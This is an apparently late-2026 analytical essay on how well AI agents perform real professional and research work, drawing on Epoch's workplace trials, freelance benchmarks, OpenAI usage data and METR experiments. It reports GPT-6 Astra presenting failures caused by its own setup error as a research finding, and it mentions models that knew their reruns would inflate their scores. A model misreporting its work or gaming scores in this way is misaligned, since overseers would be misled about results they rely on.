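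The remaining task was clerical work that takes Ho about two hours, moving a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website. Claude's browser extension struggled to copy and paste the text. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, moved the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the publish button, and a click could have sent the garbled post to more than ten thousand subscribers.

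All three attempts failed, although models were matching experts on GDPval. Ho attributes this to benchmark tasks having to be clean and self-contained so that evaluators can run them quickly and often, while real work is messy. GDPval's measure of success may also contribute to the gap. Parity means that experts prefer the model's work about as often as the professional's, but it doesn't measure how bad the model's work is when it loses. A model whose reports were slightly better than a professional's half the time and unusable the other half would reach parity, but an employer would have to check every report.

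Ho's trial is weak evidence about AI in general because he picked the tasks, knew that a model had done the work, and judged it by his own taste. The trial is also old. Ho predicted that AI would reach an even chance of succeeding between late 2027 and early 2029, depending on the task. For the website, he assumed that time horizons would reach about a day by the end of 2026, whereas recent models in METR's November update can complete tasks of about a working week.

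Agents have also become better at operating a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, taking roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes.

### Eleven tasks for a new hire

By October, Epoch had expanded the trial into a regular test. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the design in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks from five areas of Epoch's work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

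In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders judged the models' work by the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment or for picking up a pattern from examples. In one design task, Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into its graphic despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while a designer at Epoch produced a simple chart. Open-weight models struggled even on the well-defined tasks.

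### A setup error reported as a finding

One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes would be especially serious in real research. In a pilot experiment evaluating other models, Astra chose too small a token budget, which limits how much text a model can process or produce on each run. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities, when its own setup had caused them.

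A limit like this can badly distort results. Suppose a model would answer 80% of questions correctly if it always had room to finish. If 22% of its runs stop early at random and blanks count as wrong, its score falls to about 62%. In practice, early stops would probably fall mostly on hard questions, which usually take more reasoning, so a strong model that reasons at length could score below a weaker one that answers briefly.

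An experienced researcher would look at the blank runs, raise the limit and run them again. Astra may not have detected the problem, unlike the models in Owen and Bye's InnovationEval, whose logs show that they had identified that their reruns would inflate their scores. Either way, anyone who read only the write-up would form a false belief about the models.

### Why 65% can mean rejection

Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected any of this work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. They also warn that the leading score of 65% doesn't mean the models are nearly two thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met mostly the easier criteria. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

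An invented example shows how little time such a draft might save. A report is judged on 20 criteria and would take a person ten hours to write. The agent's draft meets 13 of the criteria, or 65%, but the seven it misses include the choice of method and the interpretation of the results. The person needs two hours to find the faults and seven to fix them, so using the agent saves one hour out of ten. If the person misses one of the serious faults, the organisation might have been better off without the draft.

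The average is also a poor guide to how many tasks a model would complete to the full standard. If a model met each of 20 criteria independently with probability 65%, it would meet all of them about once in 5,500 attempts. At 82% it would do so about 2% of the time, and it would need 96.6% to do so half the time. Some professional tests have much longer rubrics. One that *ShellBench* lists has 14,284 criteria for 200 tasks, or about 71 each, and a model would need 99% on each criterion to meet all of a task's criteria half the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real criteria aren't independent and a model that misunderstands the request will fail many at once.

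A fair objection to Epoch's standard is that people seldom produce finished work in one attempt without feedback either. Ho himself relies on colleagues' comments when he writes, and a new employee under the same conditions would probably fall short on some of the tasks. The scores therefore don't show that the models did worse than a new hire would have, but they do show that Epoch could not have used the work as it stood, which is what matters for a claim that a system can do the job without help.

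### November's results and the tasks that models can do

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models and published the results on 17 November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

The two models score about the same on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, so the index would not have led anyone to expect such a gap. But with only about a dozen tasks, a few results could account for much of the gap. If the October and November scores are comparable, the leading Claude model's score rose 17 points in under a month, while the leading OpenAI model's did not rise.

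On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The agent in Kapoor's shadow evaluation similarly settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't revisit it.

Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. That standard is evidently lower than the one for employees, but organisations still pay for work at that level.

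Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task from the test by October, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its own work. It can tolerate some failures because a bad chart is usually quick to spot and redo.

No model met the standard on any remaining task, partly because Epoch drops a task once a model can do it. Some models might well have met the standard on the retired chart task. As Epoch retires more tasks, the number retired may become a better measure of progress than the average score on the rest.

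### Freelance projects

Epoch's tasks come from a single research organisation. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) draws on a much wider range of work. It has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects, which average $600 each, include architectural plans, product models, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications.

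Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the version that a paid professional delivered. The main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. It has risen quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best at launch | 2.5% | 6 of 240 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1%, later 15.8% | 35 of 218, later 38 of 240 |
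| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 of 240 |

The Decoder reports that evaluators had graded only 218 of Fable 5's projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the others, its success rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%, which matches 38 successes in 240, so the evaluators probably graded the remaining 22 projects later. The November figure comes from Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which puts both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

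An all-or-nothing measure like this can rise sharply even when quality improves steadily. Suppose the quality of an agent's work follows a bell curve across projects, and the professional's work sets a fixed bar. A rate of 2.5% then puts the agent's average project about two standard deviations below the bar. A rate of 15.8% puts it one standard deviation below, and 41.3% puts it about a fifth of one below. In this simplified model, the 25-point jump in late 2026 reflects a slightly smaller improvement in quality than the earlier 13-point gain.

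That may help explain why Fable 5.2 can seem only slightly better in daily use. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that it isn't appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. On freelance projects, however, it succeeds about twice as often.

The increase reflects a stronger test setup as well as better models. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety ran each model in its developer's strongest scaffold and added the ability to operate graphical programs. Agents had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A separate critic agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center found this loop useful because agents tend to overrate their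 own work.

The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. If Fable 5 had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable deliverable would have cost about $950, compared with the average fee of $600. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same spending would come to about $360 per acceptable deliverable. The client would also have to pay someone to check which deliverables were acceptable.

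### Checking the work takes professional skill

Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center tried to replace it with an AI judge. The judge inspected both versions in the relevant software and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The researchers adjusted the judge's threshold so that its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%.

The adjustment didn't carry over to newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.90. An evaluator could use such a judge to track which system is ahead, but would greatly overestimate how much work the newest systems can do.

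A bathroom design task shows why this work can be hard for an AI to judge. The client needed a floor plan and realistic images of the redesigned room. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file and examine the geometry to catch this. Operating professional software is one of the things current agents do worst, so an AI judge that can't do the freelancer's work may also be unable to check it.

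A polished chart in a research report can hide a faulty calculation in the same way. The Center also cites OpenAI's finding that GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

### Longer projects weren't harder

METR's time horizons depend on agents succeeding less often as tasks take people longer. On the Remote Labor Index, however, the success rates of the three newest models in the mid-2026 results were flat or rose slightly as the time the professionals had needed increased. The Center therefore reports no time horizons for these projects.

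The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. A skilled person can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but agents still can't. Models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. If the longer projects include more of the work that suits agents, the combined results could hide a real effect of length within each field. The success rates were also low, between 6% and 16%, so a decline would be hard to detect.

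The same is probably true of research. Two assignments that each take an analyst a day can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent if one is mostly data analysis and the other depends on judging which findings matter.

### Professional work graded by code

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, covers still more occupations and uses no human graders. More than 250 industry experts helped build its pool of over 1,000 tasks. The tasks cover 55 fields that the designers selected using the US government's classification of occupations, leaving out physical industries. Code can verify each task's outcome, so the score doesn't depend on a grader's taste or on whether the grader knows who did the work.

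*AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (PYMNTS, July 2026) reports that agents completed about one in four of the tasks it covered. On the hardest tier, the average rate of complete success was below 1% in June. That average covers many combinations of model and scaffold, so the best may have done considerably better. Both results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

These low scores are notable because agents usually do best when software can check the result. However, the tasks are long, and a workflow that goes wrong at the last step does not count as a complete success.

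Code can check more than simple calculations. AutomationBench, another test that *ShellBench* describes, plants misleading records in 600 business workflows and then checks the final state of the simulated applications. But code can only check properties that the designers specified in advance. It would be hard to write a program to detect that Fable 5.1's graphic was too cluttered, or to identify every way an experiment's conclusion might not follow from its results.

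### How far the results apply elsewhere

Mantell and Stewart quote Epoch's conclusion that current models "cannot yet replace workers, at least not at Epoch". The qualification is important because other employers may care less about graphic style, and some would accept a report that Epoch would send back.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank the models in a different order from Epoch. They put GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they consider it bad at software engineering. Their benchmark, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks developed with 14 specialist data companies. The tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. Both rankings can be right because they are based on different tasks.

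Kan and colleagues also argue that the fields in GDPval and *Agents' Last Exam* are badly chosen. Both are designed to represent the economy, but Kan and colleagues expect the strongest models to matter most in a few valuable fields where customers can justify the price. Choosing tasks from those fields makes sense for tracking the most capable models, but it is less useful to an employer in government or property, two industries deliberately left out of GDPx.

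Graders may also be biased if they know or can guess that a model did the work. Epoch's staff were judging systems that might one day replace them, which could have made them harsher, and they might have given a colleague the benefit of the doubt because the style was familiar. GDPval reduces this risk by hiding who made each product, though experts may still recognise a model's writing. Such bias could easily affect a judgement of whether an article reads well, but it is much less likely to explain invented footnotes, a malformed 3D model or an experiment in which 22% of the runs returned nothing.

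Epoch's single attempt per task is a more serious limitation for measuring reliability. APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work, runs each of its 480 tasks eight times and reports pass^8. This produces 3,840 pieces of work per model, which an LLM judge grades. Epoch's human graders could examine each piece of work more closely, but with one run per task they could not measure how often a model would repeat its successes or mistakes.

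## Laboratory usage records and randomised trials

Epoch's staff could grade only about a dozen tasks per model, because a person had to examine every result. An AI company can study far more, because its own researchers give agents work all day and its software records most of what happens. These records cover real assignments, but the researchers choose which ones to hand over, which makes the success rates hard to interpret. Randomised trials avoid part of this problem by choosing at random when people use which tool.

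### How OpenAI measured success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September, describes how the company analysed its own researchers' use of coding agents. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The measurement works roughly like this:

1. OpenAI takes the tasks that researchers gave to coding agents from the records of their sessions.
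2. It estimates how long a person would need for each task and uses that time as a proxy for difficulty.
3. An "agentic classifier", an automatic grader that itself works as an agent, looks for evidence of how the task turned out.
4. OpenAI leaves out the tasks whose outcome remains uncertain.

In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" and reported that success rates generally rose between January and July. But a person stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

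The company changed its method for a second post on 18 November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026) and subtitled *The jagged frontier*. The new figures count only successes without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main ones:

| Tasks | Period | Estimated unaided success |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
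| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

These rates are much lower than METR's time horizons would suggest. METR's November update put the horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, yet OpenAI's agents failed or needed help on more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's tasks are tidier, which probably explains much of the difference. The two organisations may also estimate task length differently. METR times people who are new to a project, so if OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the code, a job that METR would label as eight hours might count as three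 at OpenAI. This mismatch could also explain part of the 33-fold gap that Naam found between METR's horizons and OpenAI's records.

The difference between 79% and 25% is more informative than the average, because it shows that a single success rate is a poor guide to how an agent will do on the next task. Agents aren't necessarily three times as good at monitoring, though. If most training runs go smoothly, an agent that reports no problem will usually be right, whereas code counts as a success only if it works.

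### What the success label can miss

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could change the measured success rate a lot. Suppose the classifier leaves a third of the tasks unsettled and labels 46% of the rest as successes. The true rate could then be anywhere from 31%, if all the unsettled tasks failed, to 64%, if they all succeeded. Undiscovered failures are likely to be among the unsettled tasks, and some may be among those labelled as successes.

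A result can also pass an objective check and still be unusable. METR's Spanish-language list of research notes, *Notas de investigación*, summarises a study of SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing faults in real software. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. OpenAI's classifier may apply a stricter standard than those tests, but the September post does not compare the classifier's judgements with the researchers' own. OpenAI acknowledges in the post that such measures are "complex to develop and validate".

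The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) describes interviews in which the researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made output. An analysis can run without errors and still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow, as when GPT-6 Astra presented its own setup error as a finding in Epoch's test. A careful reader will object to such a result, but a classifier that mainly checks whether the analysis was finished may record a success.

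The interviewees said that people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped to produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents. So the complaints about judgment describe autumn 2026 and may not hold for long.

Other figures in the November post measure activity. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Neither figure measures the quality of the work. OpenAI points out that spending can rise because a newer model costs more. Running time also rises when an agent gets stuck.

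Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Tasks that would take a person longer count for more in the index, and some of the ratings behind it come from Claude itself. It can't be compared with OpenAI's 46% because it doesn't measure a success rate.

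### The choice of what to delegate

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. To see how much this could matter, suppose that all tasks of two to four hours are either routine or hard, and that in March researchers assign mostly hard ones.

| | Routine tasks | Agent's success on them | Hard tasks | Agent's success on them | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
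| March | 20% | 80% | 80% | 10% | 24% |
| October, same agent, easier mix | 50% | 80% | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Following March, better agent, harder mix | 25% | 90% | 75% | 30% | 45% |

Between March and October, the overall rate nearly doubles because the researchers have learned which tasks to keep for themselves. The agent has not improved. By the following March, the agent is better at both kinds of task, and three times as good at the hard ones, but the overall rate has not changed since October because people now trust it with harder work.

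The first change is close in size to the one OpenAI reported, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't by itself show that the agents improved. Sorting tasks by length helps only a little, since tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

According to OpenAI's September post, monitoring, which agents do well, grew notably between January and August. That would raise the rate, but researchers also increasingly delegated longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower it. It is therefore hard to say whether the reported doubling overstates or understates the agents' progress. Models improved quickly on fixed tests over the same months, so it would be surprising if none of the rise came from better agents.

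OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing success rates for each kind of work in each month, then averaging them using the same weights for every month. In the invented example, using March's weights would give 24%, 24% and 42%, which puts the improvement in the right period. But this only works if the categories are fine enough. If researchers start to pick easier monitoring jobs, the success rate for monitoring will rise even if the model hasn't improved.

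### Scientists who use ChatGPT

Usage records from outside an AI company have similar problems. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more scientific expertise.

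Some of the other two thirds of the answers may also have been wrong. A scientist may stop after getting a good answer, but also after giving up, correcting the answer by hand or missing the error.

The researchers also surveyed 251 of the scientists, according to a Chinese report based on coverage in *Nature* (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*). These scientists thought ChatGPT made them almost twice as fast, and that their programming would take nearly three times as long without it. About 45% said the time spent checking and correcting answers limited ChatGPT's value.

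The participants had all signed up for an AI plan, so they probably think better of the technology than most scientists do. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville also doubts the reported gains, because he thinks people judge their own productivity badly and AI enthusiasts judge it worse. METR's best-known experiment supports his first point.

### What random assignment adds

To find out how much a tool helps, a researcher has to know how long the same work would have taken without it. Usage records don't include this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributed most of a recent speed-up to AI assistance, also had no control group. In a randomised trial, chance decides which tasks or people get the tool, so the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including how hard the tasks are.

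Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced developers of open-source software. The developers described each task they planned to do, and METR then randomly assigned whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

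If "20% faster" means that a task took 20% less time, a developer who spent 119 minutes on a task with AI thought it would have taken about 149 minutes without it, while the trial's estimate is 100. The developers were this far off even though they knew their projects well and had just done the work. Self-reported speed-ups from scientists or from OpenAI's staff therefore deserve little weight as measurements, although they may be right about the direction.

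The slowdown itself is history, because the tools have changed so much since. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR's researchers called the results an unreliable signal of how much AI now helps. METR (2026) gave these estimates:

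| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. METR still thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026 and that its estimates are too low.

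Selection is the main reason. Randomisation makes the groups alike only for tasks that enter the trial, and by late 2025 between 30% and 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others declined to take part at all. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

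A few missing tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine of them take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. If the developer withholds the tenth, the trial finds no speed-up, although AI cuts the total workload from 38 hours to 20.

An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to estimate the effect with the missing tasks and developers included. It estimated a speed-up of 20%, using assumptions that deliberately favoured large effects, which casts some doubt on claims that the true effect must have been enormous. But the assumptions are based on effects the trial observed, so the reanalysis could miss tasks as extreme as the 20-hour one.

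The second trial also had problems after randomisation. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others did unrelated work while waiting for an agent, which made it hard for them to report how long a task had taken. Some also said that the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation and tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI, so the trial wasn't always comparing how long it took to make the same product.

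### A newer model against an older one

METR's latest design removes the choice of tasks. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a METR research note of 30 November by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, describes a pilot in which everyone worked on the same problem, making a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.) Participants were randomly assigned to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active working time.

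Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

Every participant in the pilot had an AI model. Since nobody had to work without AI, it should be easier to recruit the people who rely on it most. But this also means the pilot measures uplift over an older model rather than over working without AI, so its result can't be compared with the 19% slowdown of 2025 or show how much that figure has changed.

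A 1.8-fold speed-up doesn't mean that Fable 5 produced a script 1.8 times as fast, either. In an invented example, people with an older model cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 in the first four hours, and to 19 by the end of the eighth. A group with a newer model that reached 19 minutes after 4.4 hours would show the same 1.8-fold speed-up, though its script would be only about a minute faster than the other group's at that point. When progress has nearly levelled off, a small improvement in quality saves many hours. If the older model's users were still making rapid progress at the end, the same speed-up would correspond to a much bigger difference in running time.

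The task also suits agents unusually well because, as in the similar RE-Bench problem, anyone can time the script after each change and keep whatever makes it faster. More participants would give a more precise estimate for this script, but they wouldn't show whether Fable 5 saves as much time on a literature review or on deciding which experiment to run. METR describes the work as a pilot of a method, and the method looks promising for comparing successive models, provided that METR repeats it with other kinds of research.

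### Speeding up an expert and working alone

A tool can do well on uplift and badly on unaided reliability, or the reverse. AI Engineer's write-up of a talk by METR's Joel Becker contrasts METR's time horizons, which measure what agents complete by themselves, with its developer trials, which measure what happens when people can use AI in their existing work.

A simple model shows how the two are related. Suppose an expert would need T hours for a task and an agent succeeds with probability p. The expert spends c hours instructing the agent and checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent has failed. The expert's average time is then

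c + (1 − p)T,

so the agent saves time whenever c is less than p × T.

At OpenAI's unaided success rate of 46%, an expert who gives the agent a three-hour task still has to do it themselves 54% of the time. If instructing the agent and checking its work take half an hour, the expert needs 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.12 hours on average, a speed-up of 1.4 times even though the agent fails more often than it succeeds. If they take an hour and a half, the average rises to 3.12 hours and the agent slows the expert down. The break-even point is about an hour and 23 minutes.

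In practice a failed attempt often contains something useful, and a short correction may rescue it, so the speed-up can be larger than this. That would be consistent with how highly OpenAI's researchers value agents whose judgment they criticise. In the company's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep access to frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but the answer is hard to explain if the agents only waste time.

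The same arithmetic may explain why the developers in early 2025 could lose time with models that did well on benchmarks. People who know a project well finish its tasks quickly, so T is small and there is little time to save. They also hold the code to standards that automatic tests don't check, which makes c larger. A newcomer to the same project might have saved time with the same tool.

This assumes that the expert recognises every failure. A person who can't tell a good result from a bad one may skip the checking and save almost all of the three hours, but at a 46% success rate, 54% of the results they pass on will be wrong.

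## Case reports of research done with AI

Unlike a success rate, a case report can show how a person and an AI system divided the work and how the mistakes were discovered, because it follows a single project closely.

### A hundred-page study in two weeks

At the start of October 2026, Scott Wallsten, an economist and president of the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, finished a hundred-page report on rural broadband subsidies in the United States. In *What I Learned Running a Hundred-Page Empirical Study With AI* (2026), he estimates that such a project would once have taken a year with a research assistant. This one took about two weeks with AI and no assistant. His follow-up article, *AI Can Produce Research. Who Will Produce Researchers?* (2026), puts the cost of the AI at a few hundred dollars. METR's first developer trial showed that people judge such time savings badly, but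 the gap between a year and two weeks is so large that Wallsten's estimate could be far off and he would still have saved time.

The report, *Already Being Built* (2026), compares areas that six programmes subsidised with similar areas that they didn't. One programme, the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund, awarded money by auction in 2020. Between June 2022 and December 2025, the share of locations that could buy fast broadband rose by 49 percentage points in the areas it subsidised and by 30 points in areas where the winning bidder withdrew or was rejected by the regulator. After matching similar areas, Wallsten attributes 17 points to the subsidy. He concludes that the programmes mostly paid for service that was coming anyway and made it arrive sooner.

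Wallsten chose the questions, the designs and the comparison groups. Claude, running as an agent, assembled the data, wrote and ran the code, produced the tables and drafted text. Wallsten reviewed the results and design choices at each step, but read only some of the code.

He checked the numbers with a different company's agent, OpenAI's Codex. Codex wrote separate code and reran every type of regression in the report. It also checked much of the dataset construction against the report's description of its methods. Its results matched 561 of the 563 figures in the tables. The other two contained rounding errors from converting coefficients to percentages.

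This agreement is good evidence that the calculations are right, since two separately written programs are unlikely to contain the same slip. It is weaker evidence for the conclusions, because Codex used the data Claude had assembled and the design Wallsten had chosen. A badly chosen comparison group would have produced the same misleading number in both programs. Wallsten similarly writes that someone has to notice when "a persuasive result rests on a misleading comparison".

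In the New York results, the state paid about $18,000 for each year of earlier service at one location if service means access to fast broadband, but about $1,100 if it means access to fibre, which the programme set out to build. Both calculations can be correct, and a second model would reproduce both. Choosing between them requires knowing the programme's purpose and knowing that the comparison areas, which the state had awarded to a satellite company, were already ahead on general broadband access when the data began.

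Re-estimating regressions doesn't check whether the prose matches the results either. Wallsten writes that the programmes with credible comparison groups brought service "a year or so" earlier. In the report's summary table, no programme's average reaches a full year, and the auction fund's is 0.32 years. The averages include locations where the subsidy changed nothing, so the phrase is defensible, but a reader would probably expect a larger effect than the table shows.

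Automatic checkers have improved quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured what share of errors language models detect in policy evaluations. The first reasoning models found about 30%, the best models of February 2026 found five in six, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol found 99% in July, in a test with a single error per paper. The judges in *Time to REFLECT* did far worse, but they gave reports general marks, whereas these checkers searched for defined kinds of error.

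Agents' ability to do the original work has also changed quickly. Less than a year before Wallsten's project, Lovin and Wallsten's *From Simple to Impossible* (2025) tested six agents on increasingly complex tasks with federal broadband data and concluded that complexity limited the agents' use as research assistants.

### Mollick's trial of Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes trying Claude Fable 5.2 before its public release in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). For one task, he asked the model to find an unsolved empirical problem in entrepreneurship research and do original work on it. Mowshowitz calls the result "actually interesting and useful", which is a favourable sign because Epoch AI and others have found models weak at choosing what to investigate. But a reader can find a result interesting without checking the data, so this opinion is weak evidence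 that the finding is true.

Mollick gives more detail on how he checked another task that involved research. In 1941 the poet W. H. Auden taught a literature course at the University of Michigan that assigned 6,000 pages of reading. Mollick asked Claude for a fun and engaging version of the course that would teach people about poetry. Claude gathered what survives of the course in students' notes and Auden's letters, read his published scholarship, and built a website covering 35 major works. It used separate agents to criticise the writing and compare claims with their sources. Mollick then cross-checked the site himself and with other AI systems, and found no major errors.

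Claude's first version was an accurate but dull fifteen-week course with tests. After Mollick complained, Claude made a children's game about ringing bells, and Mollick had to step in again. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, Claude wrote confident interpretations without considering what Auden had said about them. Claude fixed each problem in minutes but noticed none of them itself.

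Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions. His instructions for the first version seem clear enough, since he asked for something engaging and got something dull. The missing comparison with Auden matters more for research. An interpretation can ignore Auden's views without contradicting any source, so the fact-checking agents had nothing to correct. Like Anson Ho at Epoch, Mollick chose the tasks and judged the results himself, but he could see a fault that checking individual claims would miss.

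### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The strongest success so far is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Because the function encodes the prime numbers, this limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong.

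Alpöge gave Claude expert guidance through months of repeated work, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The magazine contrasts this with 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Alpöge recalls guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

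The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper that a person could read. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician reading 50 pages a day would need about 20 working years to finish one, and could easily miss a gap.

Lean is a programming language for proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this reduces the need to check a proof repeatedly by hand. A longer proof takes more computing time, but the kernel still checks every step. People need to read only the statement of the theorem, which is short.

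Mathematicians still had to make sure that the code proved what it was supposed to prove. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof that an AI system writes in Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports how the proof met each test within a day:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
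2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these come with a proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

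The last checks ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. He used Claude Code to run the checks, but the verdicts came from Lean and an independent kernel, so they did not depend on Claude's judgment. He published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the checks. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, made with Claude, which passed the same kinds of check.

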